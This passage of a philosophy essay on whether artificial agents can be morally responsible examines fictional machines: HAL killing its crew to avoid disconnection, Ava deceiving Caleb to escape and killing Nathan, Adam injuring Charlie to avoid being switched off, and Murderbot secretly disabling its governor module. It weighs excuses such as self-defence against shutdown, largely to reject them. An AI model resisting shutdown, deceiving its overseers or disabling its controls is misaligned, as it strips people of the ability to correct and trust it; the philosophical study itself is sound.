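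The novel provides some evidence for that diagnosis. One of the 9000-series computers at Mission Control developed the same psychosis, so the trouble was probably not peculiar to HAL. But Clarke also compares HAL to a neurotic, and says it might have managed its condition as most people manage theirs. HAL also planned its final attack well, pretending to surrender before it opened the airlock doors. A disorder that left this much judgement intact would probably reduce HAL's blame without removing it.

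Brainwashing would be an excuse if it had left HAL unable to think for itself. Dennett's test is whether the agent still responds to reasons and new evidence. The only sign he sees that HAL might fail this test is that it made a mistake, although 9000-series computers were supposed to be incapable of error. He gives this little weight because HAL, like any intelligent machine, must take short cuts when it searches for solutions, and these sometimes lead to errors. Turing had already said in 1946 that a machine expected to be infallible could not also be intelligent.

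Kubrick's explanation gives this excuse more support than Dennett allows. The mistake may matter mainly because HAL could not accept having made it. In the film, HAL insists that no computer of its kind has ever been wrong, even with a working antenna part as evidence against it. If its training made that belief impossible to correct, HAL could not respond to reasons on the one subject that mattered most. But it still responded to reasons about almost everything else, and someone who cannot admit a mistake is not usually excused for killing the people who noticed it. The test also does not address a harder worry about manipulation, which is whether an agent that reasons well can be responsible when someone else chose its values.

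### Self-defence and ignorance

In the other two excuses HAL's mind is working properly. Someone under duress does a terrible thing for an overwhelmingly good reason, and Dennett takes killing in self-defence as the clearest case. Many lawyers would separate self-defence from duress. As *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* explains, some defences justify an act that would otherwise be a crime, while excuses only reduce the blame for it. HAL did nothing wrong if it killed the crew in justified self-defence, but if it acted under duress, the killing was wrong and we should blame HAL less for it.

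Dennett imagines himself as HAL's lawyer. He would argue that disconnecting HAL was not murder, because Bowman removed the memory blocks intact and someone could have put them back. He would call it an assault that left HAL in a coma against its will. That seems to hurt the defence, since killing four people is a wildly excessive response to a reversible coma. The argument therefore depends on what HAL believed. In the novel, HAL thinks that disconnection is death, because it has never slept and does not know that it could wake again. Dennett says this ignorance might be excusable, and that we might blame HAL's trainers for not explaining this to it.

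But HAL had spent the voyage looking after three men in hibernation and knew they were supposed to wake up. Although this did not prove that a computer could be restarted, it gave HAL good reason to wonder, and HAL could have asked. Failing to ask is the same fault as throwing away the gym's instruction booklet unread. HAL's ignorance is still a partial excuse, because a frightened person might not think to ask either.

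Self-defence also has to be directed at someone who poses a threat. Poole and Bowman had discussed disconnecting HAL, but the three hibernating crew members had not. In the novel, HAL may have expected them to help Bowman once awake, but killing people because of what they might do later is not normally self-defence. Dennett adds that letting someone die out of fear for one's own life is not murder. This might help excuse HAL's refusal to let Bowman back into the ship in the film, but HAL actively killed the others.

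Dennett's last argument is that HAL may have believed its disconnection would endanger the whole mission. A person who thought the mission mattered more than anything else would have faced the same dilemma, and he asks readers what they would have done. This makes HAL's choice easier to understand, but many fanatics have killed for a cause they valued above everything else, and we don't excuse them.

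Dennett's defence shows that HAL is the kind of agent whose guilt is worth arguing about. His essay opens with an accident in 1981, when a robotic arm crushed a repairman in a Japanese factory, and nobody pleads ignorance or self-defence on behalf of the arm. For HAL, these excuses seem to reduce the blame for Poole's death, and perhaps for the attack on Bowman, but they don't seem enough to clear it of killing the sleeping crew members.

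### What the mission planners owe

The planners never told HAL to kill anyone. They told it to keep a secret from two people it worked with every day, although its makers had built it to report the truth. They also ordered it to continue the mission alone in the "ultimate emergency". That order covered what to do if the crew died, and did not permit HAL to kill them. But together, the orders made killing the crew a way to resolve the conflict between secrecy and truthfulness, because HAL would then have nobody left to deceive.

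If the planners had ordered the killings, they would have intended the deaths and would be as guilty as anyone who hires a killer. Giving orders that make killing look necessary is a different wrong, and how bad it is depends on what the planners could have foreseen. Clarke says that HAL's builders did not fully understand its psychology. That may be true, but other 9000-series computers were available on the ground. The one at Mission Control also broke down, which suggests that testing the same conflict before launch could have revealed the danger. The planners could also have let HAL tell the astronauts that it could not discuss certain subjects. Their reason for secrecy was a study in which people who believed they had met aliens sometimes became violent. Bowman suspects that they also wanted an advantage over other countries.

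Perhaps no single planner knew enough to see the danger. The security officials knew about the secret, and the engineers knew how HAL handled the truth. *Operational Agency* describes a legal doctrine that combines what several employees know into the knowledge of one corporate "mind". Under a doctrine like that, the space agency could be at fault even if none of its staff knew both facts. This helps to close a possible responsibility gap, although it faults the organisation without identifying which people to blame.

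The planners' fault does not cancel HAL's. Suppose they had told a human doctor on board both to answer the crew's questions honestly and to hide the purpose of the voyage. We would sympathise if the strain made the doctor ill, but we would be appalled if he killed his patients to end the conflict when he could have revealed the secret. HAL might not have had that option if it were incapable of breaking an order. But it violated its commitment to truth when it lied to Bowman about the life-support system, and it is hard to see why it could not have broken the secrecy order instead.

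### Whether the excuses only describe a design fault

An engineer might say that this discussion of excuses just describes a defective product in more words than necessary. HAL received instructions it could not reconcile, another computer of the same model failed in the same way, and the remedy is to fix the design.

All of that could be true without making the excuses redundant. If a brain tumour makes a gentle man violent, a surgeon can describe the fault in purely physical terms, and the tumour still excuses the man. A design fault defeats the maker's purpose, but an excuse depends on what we can fairly expect of the agent. If Spitenik refused to fire in the schoolyard, its commanders might send it back for repair, but it would have done nothing that needed excusing.

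Faults also differ in whether an explanation could correct them. If HAL attacked because it thought disconnection was death, someone could have prevented the attack by telling it the truth, but explaining things to HAL would not have helped if the cause was a blown fuse. A mistaken belief works through the agent's reasons, as human ignorance does. The engineer can reply that the makers also designed the way HAL reasons. This objection is serious, but it applies to holding any designed agent responsible, and it would apply just as much if HAL had no fault.

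In Clarke's sequel, *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982), HAL's creator, Dr Chandra, restarts it. A new crew needs HAL's help to escape a disaster that will probably destroy HAL. Chandra explains the danger, and HAL agrees to stay behind so that the crew can get away.

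## Ava and Adam: whether responsibility needs consciousness or moral feeling

Clarke tells readers what HAL is thinking, so they know that keeping the secret gives it something like a feeling of guilt. People who met a real android could only observe what it did and said, and might never learn whether it felt anything. The people around Ava and Adam, two androids from more recent fiction, face this problem, and both androids defy the men who own them.

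Philosophers call an agent "phenomenally conscious" if it has experiences, so that there is something it is like to be that agent. Sentience is narrower and means the ability to feel pleasure and pain. List thinks a system could have free will without having any experiences. Whether such a system could deserve blame or praise is a further question.

### What the two androids do

In Alex Garland's film *Ex Machina* (2014), Nathan, the head of an internet company, invites a young programmer called Caleb to his remote house to judge whether an android called Ava is conscious. Nathan built Ava and keeps her locked up. She acts as though she is attracted to Caleb and warns him not to trust Nathan. Nathan later reveals that the real test was whether Ava could use Caleb to escape. He intended her to try but not to succeed, but Caleb has already reprogrammed the locks. In the fight that follows,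 Ava and another android stab Nathan to death. Ava then leaves Caleb trapped in the house.

Ian McEwan's novel *Machines Like Me* (2019) is set in an alternative 1982 in which Turing is still alive. Charlie buys an android called Adam, who makes him a lot of money by trading on the financial markets. Adam also knows that Charlie's girlfriend, Miranda, once lied in court. She accused a man of raping her to punish him for raping her friend, who had killed herself. Adam gives the trading profits to good causes and sends the police evidence of Miranda's lie. Charlie destroys him with a hammer, and Miranda goes to prison.

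### Himma's argument from the standard conditions

Kenneth Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, starts from two capacities that philosophers generally require of a moral agent. His argument is roughly this:

1. A responsible agent must be able to choose its acts freely and to know right from wrong.
2. An agent can have these capacities only if it is conscious.
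3. So an agent that is not conscious is not responsible for what it does.

The first premise is close to the control and knowledge conditions, and few philosophers would reject it. Himma divides knowledge of right and wrong into four abilities. The agent must have concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible". It must grasp basic principles, such as the one against deliberately harming innocent people. It must notice which facts make a principle relevant and apply the principle correctly in clear cases, such as setting fire to someone.

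Himma accepts that none of these conditions explicitly mentions consciousness, and Ava would not obviously lack any of the four abilities if she felt nothing. She could surely work out that a man locked in an isolated house may die there, and that leaving him there falls under the rule against killing. Himma also supports the second premise with a more general claim, that praise and censure are rational only towards beings that can feel things like pride and shame.

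But we blame dead people, who will never feel ashamed again. Himma could answer that they were able to feel shame when they acted. Even so, whether reproach would achieve anything is a different question from whether it is deserved. It would be pointless to try to shame an android that feels nothing, but the android may still have done something blameworthy.

### Véliz's moral zombies

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary physical copy of a person that behaves exactly as the person would but has no experiences. It cries at sad films without feeling sad. Carissa Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, asks whether a zombie that gave to charity or betrayed a friend would be responsible for doing so. She argues that it would not:

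1. A responsible agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
2. To do that, it must understand what it is to harm or benefit someone.
3. Only a being that has felt pain and pleasure can understand this.
4. So an agent that has never felt anything is not responsible, however it behaves.

Véliz does not require the agent to have felt the particular pain it causes. Someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour because they know what other pains are like. But a robot that offers to carry someone's heavy shopping has no idea how aching arms feel. Véliz says the person's struggle is therefore an instruction for the robot, not a reason.

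Véliz also argues that a machine without feelings cannot care about anything. Its "values" would be items on a list, perhaps weighted by importance. She follows David Hume, who held that beliefs alone do not move anyone to act morally. She expects such lists to go wrong because they contain only stand-ins for moral reasons. If a programmer tells a machine not to make people cry, it will not vaccinate children. The programmer can add an exception for vaccines, but the machine may fail again in the next case nobody thought of.

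This is a good objection to crude rules, but it doesn't apply to zombies, since a zombie would by definition vaccinate the child whenever a person would. Her case against zombies therefore depends on the claims that understanding harm and caring about it both require feeling.

### Understanding pain without feeling it

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025), one of the most detailed replies to Véliz, Jen Semler argues that an agent could have every capacity that responsibility requires without having any experiences. A robot might know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that pain changes how they behave and that causing it is bad. It would lack only the knowledge of what pain feels like. Semler thinks the rest is enough for the robot to know its obligations and how to meet them.

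Semler uses the example of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Philosophers disagree about whether she learns something new when she first sees red, but most assume that she already had the concept of red. In *Ex Machina*, Caleb tells Ava the same story and compares a computer to Mary in the room and a human to Mary after she walks out. If Semler is right, Ava could be like Mary in the room and still know that it was wrong to abandon Caleb.

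A few real people are born unable to feel physical pain. They come closer to the moral case than Mary does, and we would still blame one of them for breaking somebody's arm. Semler points out that we also think it is wrong to hurt an octopus, although we cannot imagine what its suffering is like. Véliz would answer that all of us, including people who feel no physical pain, have been frightened or unhappy and can extend that experience to other cases. Semler replies that such extensions are often poor. Someone who has been sad should not claim to know from this what depression is like, and a man can grasp the moral importance of what women face at work without having experienced it.

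Neither side has a decisive example, because every agent we know to have moral understanding is also conscious. Semler admits that this makes the argument partly speculative, and asks defenders of Véliz's view to explain why a small amount of experience would matter so much. Part of the answer might be that an agent learns from experience why pain matters, while an agent without experience could learn only that people object to pain. But we learn much of what we know about right and wrong from other people, and an android that had learned from them that an act would cause terrible suffering could not easily claim to have had no idea the act was wrong.

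On caring, Semler argues that desires need not involve feelings. Someone who wants a marker pen to write on a whiteboard usually has no particular feeling about the pen. An android could likewise want other people to do well, and act on that desire. Semler adds that few philosophers think we help others only to feel good. That is true, but Véliz does not need to claim that we do. She argues that nothing would matter to an agent without feelings, and the desire for a pen may matter to us only because we feel something about other things. Semler's argument about understanding is stronger than the one about caring.

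### Standardists and functionalists

Writers on machine ethics often divide the field into standardists and functionalists. Søvik (2022), in *How a non-conscious robot could be an agent*, takes these labels from the philosophers Behdadi and Munthe. Standardists think a moral agent must have certain internal states, such as rationality, free will or consciousness. Functionalists think the right behaviour and reactions are enough, regardless of internal states.

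Himma and Véliz are standardists, and so in effect are Semler and List, who require beliefs, desires and moral judgement but not experience. The label "standardist" therefore covers both people who think responsibility needs consciousness and people who think it doesn't.

The functionalists Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders propose a "mind-less morality" in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They count a system as an agent if it responds to its surroundings, can change its state without being prompted, and can change the rules by which it does so. An agent is a moral agent if its actions can do good or evil, and it needs no free will or mental states. It is good if all its actions respect a defined moral threshold, and evil if any action violates it. Earlier in McEwan's novel, Adam breaks Charlie's wrist when Charlie tries to switch him off. On this definition, Adam's reasons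 would count only so far as they showed in his behaviour.

As Véliz explains, Floridi and Sanders call an agent "accountable" if it is the source of a good or evil act, and "responsible" only if it also had the right intentional states. Ava would be accountable for Nathan's death in this sense even if she had no mind. Véliz objects that calling something a moral agent already means we can praise or blame it. The dispute is partly about words, since Floridi and Sanders do not say that a mindless agent deserves blame. Their account would help someone decide which machines to watch or restrict, but it does not conflict with Himma's view of who is blameworthy.

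Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, goes further, arguing that a robot which reliably followed society's moral rules would be a responsible agent. We can't observe other people's reasons directly, so our practices of praise and blame mostly train behaviour. When a man breaks a promise to help a friend move house because he wants to finish watching a match, his friend's resentment gives him an unpleasant experience to avoid next time, but doesn't teach him why breaking promises is wrong. Gogoshin thinks that requiring more than good behaviour from robots would also mean excluding many people. But people who judge by behaviour usually treat it as evidence of something else. The friend would stop resenting the man after learning that the man had been unconscious in hospital, even though he still hadn't kept his promise.

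Behdadi and Munthe propose dropping the dispute over whether machines are really moral agents and asking instead how far to include them in human practices that normally assume responsibility. Véliz finds this unsatisfying because the practical decision depends on whether machines are moral agents. If Ava is not one, someone else must answer for what she did.

### Responsibility without consciousness

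According to Gogoshin, List has a separate account of responsibility with three conditions. The agent must be able to make moral judgements about its options and respond to them correctly, must have access to the information this requires, and must have enough control to choose. List says a corporation can meet the first condition through its ethics committee or compliance department, and he sees no reason in principle why an AI system could not meet all three. He thinks consciousness matters instead for whether an agent is owed the full range of rights and protections. Semler points out, however, that companies contain conscious people, so they do not show that an agent with no consciousness anywhere in it could be responsible.

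Søvik tries to show how a robot might become responsible. He thinks a child starts life without free will and gradually acquires it as memories of good and bad results build up into a self that shapes later choices. He treats responsibility as the capacity to change how one acts, through normal reasoning, in response to praise and blame. A robot could store its experiences, compare possible actions with its goals, and treat blame as a result to avoid. Søvik believes that humans have a non-physical form of consciousness that robots lack, but he argues that this matters little here, because physical processes in the brain probably cause our choices.

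Søvik supports this with examples of things people do without being aware of them. In an experiment by the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio and colleagues, people drew cards from two decks, guided by clues. After a while they began to sweat just before drawing from the wrong deck, but they didn't consciously work out the pattern until several minutes later. Søvik adds that a man whose wife has complained about the toilet seat may start putting it down without ever thinking about it. But the man was conscious when she complained, and he knows what it is like to be annoyed. Søvik accepts that an agent that had never been conscious would be different.

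Søvik also concedes that his robot would have no understanding in the ordinary sense, and that blame would not feel bad to it. Véliz says much the same about algorithms. They reach opposite conclusions because Søvik denies that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, and thinks we hold people responsible in order to improve their behavior. His view resembles Schlick's, but adds that blame must work through the agent's reasoning. He suggests that "correcting" might be a better word than "punishing" when the wrongdoer is a robot. Even if everything Søvik says about robots is right, it doesn't settle whether Ava deserves blame.

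### What psychopaths show

Psychopaths are sentient, and some are highly intelligent, but they show little guilt or sympathy. They can report what other people consider wrong without sharing the conviction. Véliz uses them to show that intelligence alone does not produce moral agency. She agrees with the philosopher Neil Levy that they are not full moral agents, because they don't respond to moral reasons as moral reasons and are not to blame for being that way. On her view, sentience is necessary but not sufficient, since a responsible agent may also need emotions such as guilt and compassion.

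But psychopaths are also a problem for Véliz. They have felt pain, so they meet her requirement for understanding what it is to hurt someone. If they are still not responsible, they must lack something else, and the obvious candidate is concern for other people. Véliz suggests that they may feel less pain than others, since the most callous psychopaths also tend to tolerate pain best. That might explain why they lack concern, but the lack of concern would still be what excuses them.

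Psychopaths are a difficult case for Semler too. They are usually good at working out what others feel (cognitive empathy) but poor at sharing those feelings (affective empathy). An android without consciousness could have only cognitive empathy, so if lacking affective empathy excuses psychopaths, it should also excuse the android. Semler replies that psychopaths may understand morality well and just be bad people. If they do have an excuse, it may come from their poor self-control and planning, which an android need not share. Psychopaths differ from other people in several ways at once, so their case can't show which difference matters.

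Suppose a psychopathic swindler notices that a widow is terrified of ending up poor, and uses her fear to take her savings. He seems to understand what losing the money would mean to her, because the fraud depends on it. His best excuse is that her fear could never have moved him to stop. Many people would blame him anyway, and those who would not must think that a capacity for concern is part of the control that responsibility requires. Ava's position is similar, since her escape depended on knowing that Caleb was lonely and wanted to rescue her.

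### Praise for Adam

The philosopher Nomy Arpaly, whom Véliz quotes, holds that someone deserves praise for doing the right thing only if they do it for the reasons that make it right. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because a policeman is watching does not deserve much praise for honesty. Adam's gifts to good causes are also a weak example of praiseworthy action, because he has little use for money and Charlie thinks of the profits as his own.

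Adam's exposure of Miranda's lie is a better example. Although he says he loves her, he reports her because he thinks people should answer for perjury, even when the man they accuse has done something terrible. These reasons concern truth and fair trials, not how anyone feels. Semler argues that an agent can have abstract concepts like equality without any experience, and the same is probably true of perjury. So a version of Adam that felt nothing might still act for the right reasons here, though this would be harder when comforting a child. Véliz could reply that justice matters only because people can suffer from injustice. Adam also gives little weight to Miranda's grief for her friend, or to Mark, a neglected boy she and Charlie hope to adopt. If Adam cannot feel anything, that might partly excuse his harshness, and he could still deserve credit for his honesty.

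Praise and blame may also need different kinds of control. Susan Wolf argued in *Asymmetrical Freedom* (1980) that a person can deserve praise even if their good character left them unable to act otherwise, but that nobody deserves blame for an act they could not avoid. If she is right, Adam could still deserve praise for speaking up even if his values left him unable to keep quiet, but Ava would have an excuse if she had been unable to let Caleb out.

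Praise and blame also differ in what they require of an agent's motives. Adam deserves praise only if he acted for good reasons, whereas Ava could be blameworthy without hating Caleb, since indifference to whether he lived would be enough. However, it may be unfair to blame her for indifference if she was built unable to care. An android that could reason about morality but couldn't care about anyone might therefore deserve some praise for being honest, even though it had an excuse for being cold.

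### If nobody can tell whether Ava feels anything

The film never establishes whether Ava is conscious. The views above treat that uncertainty differently.

| View | What it requires | What follows for Ava |
|---|---|---|
| Himma | Free choice and knowledge of right and wrong, which both need consciousness | We cannot say whether she is to blame until we know whether she is conscious |
| Véliz | Sentience, and perhaps moral emotions | She is not to blame unless there is good evidence that she feels |
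| Semler | Acting on moral reasons and understanding them | She may be to blame whether or not she feels |
| List | Moral judgement, knowledge and control | She may be to blame whether or not she feels |
| Søvik | Being able to improve, through reasoning, when others praise or blame her | She is responsible to the degree that she could improve, though her feelings affect how we should treat her |
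| Gogoshin | Being able to follow society's moral rules reliably | She is responsible if she has that ability |
| Floridi and Sanders | Being a source of good or evil | She is accountable for killing Nathan and trapping Caleb, but this does not settle whether she deserves blame |

Véliz puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a machine is sentient, although she allows that caution may be right once machines become very similar to us. Gogoshin reports that the philosopher John Danaher would have us treat a robot that appears to suffer like anything else that appears to suffer, because behaviour is our only evidence of suffering in human beings too. His proposal concerns how we should treat robots, not whether they are to blame. Gogoshin warns that a machine could imitate pain to lure in someone kind and harm them, which may be what happened to Caleb.

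Nathan's test makes Ava's behaviour especially poor evidence of feeling. She can escape only by winning Caleb's sympathy, so she has a motive to seem frightened and affectionate whether or not she is. Near the end, she smiles as she leaves, with nobody watching. That smile is better evidence because she has no one to deceive, though a machine trained on human faces might smile out of habit.

There is much better evidence that Ava knew what she was doing. She predicted how Caleb would react to the thought of Nathan switching her off, and relied on it. That would not satisfy Véliz, who distinguishes predicting distress from understanding it. But if being able to predict distress is enough, Ava can't plead ignorance of what being locked in would mean to Caleb.

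## Maeve and Murderbot: whether a designed character can be the machine's own

Nathan wanted Ava to try to escape, but he left her to work out how. Maeve, an android in the television series *Westworld*, learns that somebody wrote her whole escape into her code, including her wish to get away. She seems to know right from wrong and to feel as much as any person, so the doubts about Ava hardly apply to her. But people die during the escape, and it is hard to know whether to blame her for acting on a desire that someone else gave her.

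Every designed machine raises this worry to some degree, because its makers choose what it will care about. Some philosophers accept the design argument, which is that this choice is enough to stop a machine from being responsible, however much like us it became.

### Maeve's escape and Murderbot's hack

The first season of *Westworld* (2016) takes place in a theme park where rich guests do as they please with androids called hosts. Maeve, a host who runs the saloon, starts to remember the times guests have killed her. She bullies two technicians into raising her intelligence and giving her command over other hosts, then sets out for the train to the mainland with a few allies, who kill several guards. On the way, Bernard, the park's head of programming, looks at her code on a tablet and tells her that someone has given her a new storyline, in which she recruits other hosts, gets to the train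 and goes on to the mainland. Maeve breaks the tablet and insists that the decisions are her own.

Maeve reaches the train. She once played a homesteader with a young daughter, and one of the technicians has written down for her where in the park the girl is. Maeve has already told him that the girl was never really her child, but after watching a mother and daughter in the carriage, she gets off just before the train leaves. In the second season Ford, the park's creator, tells her in a message that he had meant her to escape, and that she stayed for her child. So she departed from his storyline when she left the train, although her love for the girl came with a part that the park had also written for her.

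The narrator of Martha Wells's *All Systems Red* (2017) is a security android, made partly from cloned human tissue, that privately calls itself Murderbot. A company rents it out to guard teams of scientists on other planets. A "governor module" inside it punishes disobedience with pain and can kill it. Murderbot has hacked the module, told nobody, and spent thousands of hours on television serials. It still does its job, though not very well. It is thinking about its favourite serial when a huge creature attacks two of the scientists, but it goes in to rescue them. Later an enemy plugs in a device that would make it kill its clients, and it shoots itself before the device can take over. At the end the team's leader, Dr Mensah, buys it and offers it a home, but it slips away because it doesn't want anyone else to decide what it wants.

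The governor module forced Murderbot to do things it did not want to do, like the gun to the head in compatibilists' examples of coercion. Whoever rewrote Maeve changed what she wanted, so she had nothing to resist. Schlick would have excused what Murderbot did before it hacked the module, but he would have found no compulsion in Maeve's case. However, the hack only removed a threat and left Murderbot's designed motives in place. The company built Murderbot to protect its clients, and it still protects them, so its loyalty may be as much a product of design as Maeve's wish to escape.

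### The design argument

Most arguments against machine responsibility pick a capacity, such as consciousness, and claim that machines lack it. Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), point out that a roboticist can always promise to add the missing capacity to the next model. So they imagine a robot with every such capacity, including one that is conscious, has emotions, reflects on its own desires, and adopts the values it thinks have the best reasons behind them. They argue that this robot still might not be responsible, because responsibility also depends on how it came to be this way.

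They rely on an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Beth is just as talented, but after years of careful thought she values many things above philosophy. Their dean cannot persuade Beth to work like Ann, so he hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and brainwashers to give Beth the same values and erase any that compete with them. Beth now loves long days in the office and, like Ann, endorses her values when she reflects on them. Mele thinks that Ann is autonomous, meaning that she governs herself, and that Beth is not, although their minds no longer differ in any relevant way.

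Dennett's test for brainwashing, which HAL mostly passed, would not identify Beth as brainwashed. She still responds to reasons and evidence, but she weighs them with values that the dean chose.

Mele's explanation is that Beth's new values are compelled. A value is "practically unsheddable" if the person cannot bring about conditions in which they could get rid of it or greatly weaken it. Such a value is compelled unless the person arranged to be stuck with it. Someone who pays a hypnotist to make her hate cigarettes for good has arranged to be stuck with that hatred, so it can still be her own. A value can be compelled even if it did not replace an old one. Mele imagines a devil who creates a person with unsheddable values already in place, and he counts those as compelled too.

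Hakli and Mäkelä think robots are in the same position as the devil's creature. Their argument is roughly this:

1. An agent is responsible for an act only if it is autonomous, at least to some degree.
2. An agent is not autonomous with respect to a value that it cannot shed and did not arrange to be stuck with.
3. Engineers give every robot some basic values that it cannot shed.
4. So the robot's responsibility for acts rooted in those values is undermined.

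They accept that genes and upbringing may determine our characters, so they do not argue that robots are unfree simply because something else determined a robot's character. They claim that engineering a robot is closer to what the dean did to Beth than to the way Ann came by her love of work. They present the argument as a diagnosis of why most people doubt that robots can be responsible, and do not call it a proof.

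### Why learning does not help

One reply is that engineers now train a machine's character instead of writing it line by line, and it often turns out in ways they did not expect. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that a machine needs a reason to learn anything. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things out and does more of whatever scores well. Somebody has to supply the scoring rule, and without it the machine would do nothing. They treat this rule as a desire, in the spirit of Dennett's intentional stance. The desire steers everything the machine learns, and the machine cannot shed it. Nobody designed Murderbot to enjoy serials, but on this view it learned to enjoy them only because its makers had already given it something to want.

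The rule used to score a machine in training is not necessarily what the machine comes to want. Similarly, a dog trained with biscuits to walk at heel may come to want biscuits, or to please its owner, rather than to walk at heel. But whatever the machine came to want, the desire would still have come from a process it did not control. Whether the desire is the machine's own then depends on whether the machine could give it up.

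Hakli and Mäkelä compare robots with the son of a tyrannical soldier. The son absorbs his father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a couple of years of killing he grows uneasy, goes through a crisis, gives up nearly everything he believed in and becomes a peace activist. They doubt that we can even imagine a robot doing this. Wells's readers seem to imagine one, although that doesn't show that anyone could build it. The son presumably grew uneasy because he still felt pity, or something like it, which his father had never managed to remove. That value helped him overturn most of his others, and a robot with several values could change in the same way.

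Human babies are a bigger problem for the argument. A baby that wanted nothing would learn nothing. Babies are born wanting food, warmth and company, and hardly anyone sheds all of these wants. A hunger striker refuses to eat but is still hungry. Hakli and Mäkelä cannot reply that nobody engineered the baby, because they say the source of a compelled value need not be an agent. If evolution can compel a value just as an engineer can, premise 2 threatens everyone's responsibility. Hakli and Mäkelä could say that people can shed more of their values than robots can, but that is a difference of degree, and engineers might reduce it.

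### Ernie and Professor Plum

Philosophers of free will have debated the same problem using imagined cases of designed human beings. In Mele's *Free Will and Luck* (2006), a goddess called Diana lives in a deterministic universe and wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the laws of nature and the exact state of the world, so she can work out which fertilised egg, placed in a particular woman, will grow into someone who brings the event about. She assembles that egg atom by atom. The child, Ernie, has an ordinary upbringing and becomes an unusually rational and self-controlled man. Thirty years later he deliberates carefully and does what Diana planned.

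Some people feel that Ernie is not responsible, because Diana fixed what he would do before he was born. But in a deterministic universe, earlier events fix what every fertilised egg will grow up to do. Ernie's egg differs only in that someone intended the result, and this gives Ernie no less control than anyone else has. So if Ernie is not responsible, nobody in a deterministic universe is, which is a problem for compatibilists. Mele does not endorse this argument and takes no side on whether determinism rules out responsibility.

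Derk Pereboom, the sceptic about deserved blame, reaches the same conclusion more gradually in *Living without Free Will* (2001), through four cases in which Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons. In each case, Plum acts in character and on his own desires, and could have responded to a good enough reason to stop.

1. Neuroscientists control Plum's brain by something like radio and make him reason selfishly about whether to kill her.
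2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the start of his life so that he would often reason selfishly, and have not interfered since.
3. Plum's family and community trained him to be selfish when he was too young to resist.
4. Plum grew up normally in a deterministic universe and turned out selfish.

Pereboom expects us to excuse Plum in the first case. He then argues that no case differs from the one before it in a way that could make Plum responsible. He holds that the best explanation of why we excuse Plum in the first case is that factors beyond Plum's control determined what he did, and this is equally true in the last case.

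An ordinary android is like Plum in the second case. Maeve is also like Plum in the second case, and partly like him in the first, because somebody wrote her character and somebody changed it shortly before she acted.

### Accepting that designed agents are responsible

One reply is to deny that Ernie and Plum have an excuse. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility: Agents' Histories and Little Agents*, quotes Harry Frankfurt, who held that if someone acts on a desire, is wholeheartedly behind it, and the desire fits in with the rest of their mind, then "it really does not matter how he got that way". Michael McKenna has defended a similar reply to Pereboom by going through the cases in reverse. He starts with the last case, where we are not sure that the normal Plum has an excuse, and argues that if nothing important changes between the cases, we should not be sure that Plum has one in the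 first case either.

This reply commits us to blaming people whom almost everyone would excuse. Mele imagines an exceptionally nice woman who worked hard to become so. Someone gives her the values of a ruthless killer overnight, without her consent, and she acts on them the next morning. By Frankfurt's standard, she is as responsible as any other killer, so long as the new values fit together well enough.

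*How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (Altehenger, Menges and Schulte, 2024) defends only one kind of blame for machines. It argues that a machine's conduct can show something bad about it, so that disapproving of the machine is fitting, but does not claim that the machine deserves punishment or owes anyone an explanation. The paper compares Travis, a taxi driver who cares only about profit, with Tesber, a self-driving taxi with the same overriding goal. Each comes across a man lying in a narrow lane at night, works out that nobody is watching and that stopping would take time, and runs him over. We think Travis callous because he doesn't care about the man. The paper argues that Tesber literally doesn't care either, because it lacks any desire for what is right or good.

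This kind of blame depends on what an act shows about the agent, so it is not clear why the agent's origin should matter. We could say that the woman with the killer's values is now cruel and still think it very unfair to punish her. The design argument is much more convincing against punishment than against this sort of disapproval. Some readers may still feel that disapproving of Tesber is not very different from disapproving of a bad road.

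### Looking for a difference between manipulation and upbringing

Compatibilists who excuse Beth but blame ordinary wrongdoers need a relevant difference between the two cases. The most natural suggestion is that someone else intended what Beth would become. Pereboom replies that we would excuse Plum just as readily if a machine formed by pure chance were interfering with his brain.

Mele points instead to what the manipulation destroyed. In his 2025 paper he restates a set of four conditions that together excuse an agent:

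1. For years the agent's values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing.
2. The agent was responsible for having those values.
3. Someone recently transformed the values, without the agent's consent, so that the act became attractive.
4. As a result, the agent either could not bring themselves to do otherwise, or could do so only because of other values that were implanted at the same time.

The nice woman meets all four conditions. A newly built android does not meet the first two, because it had no earlier character to lose. Mele's main reason for excusing manipulated people therefore does not support the idea that being designed is an excuse in itself. This does not show that the android is responsible, since it may have some other excuse.

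Mele goes further and asks whether a responsible agent needs a past at all. He imagines Athena, who magically comes into existence with a full set of beliefs, desires and values, and who can shed any of those values. If she is possible, he thinks she could be responsible for the first thing she does. He also imagines "minutelings", cloned human bodies that technicians keep unconscious for years and then load with a copy of a real person's psychology. They live for no more than a minute after waking. If a minuteling faces the same moral decision as the person it copies, Mele does not know whether the minuteling is responsible for what it decides. So he requires only that a responsible agent lack a certain kind of bad history.

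This leaves Hakli and Mäkelä with a narrower argument than they might want. An android that could revise any of its values would be like Mele's Athena, except that a manufacturer made it, and Mele sees no obstacle to Athena's being responsible if such a being can exist. The objection to real machines would then be that they cannot change what they care about, which concerns their abilities rather than their origins. Hakli and Mäkelä set out to avoid this kind of objection because engineers may one day overcome it.

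The question of origins is harder in the case of two children, Mickey, who is kind, and Mike, who is a little rascal. While Mike sleeps, manipulators replace his values with copies of Mickey's, and the next morning he is kind to a playmate. Neither boy has yet been responsible for anything, so Mele's four conditions do not cover Mike. Mele is still strongly disinclined to give Mike moral credit, because the kind act came from implanted values and he would have had no chance of doing it without them. McKenna objects that a child's first values are always a matter of luck, so their source should not matter. Mele answers that even small children learn from the results of what they do, and so have a modest share in shaping their values before they are responsible for them. Mike loses that share when the manipulators replace his values.

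This answer might also apply to machines. If an android had spent years learning how its behaviour affected people and adjusting accordingly, it would have helped make its own character, even though it did not choose where it started. Replacing its values after that would be more like what happened to Beth than its original design was.

### Companies as designed agents

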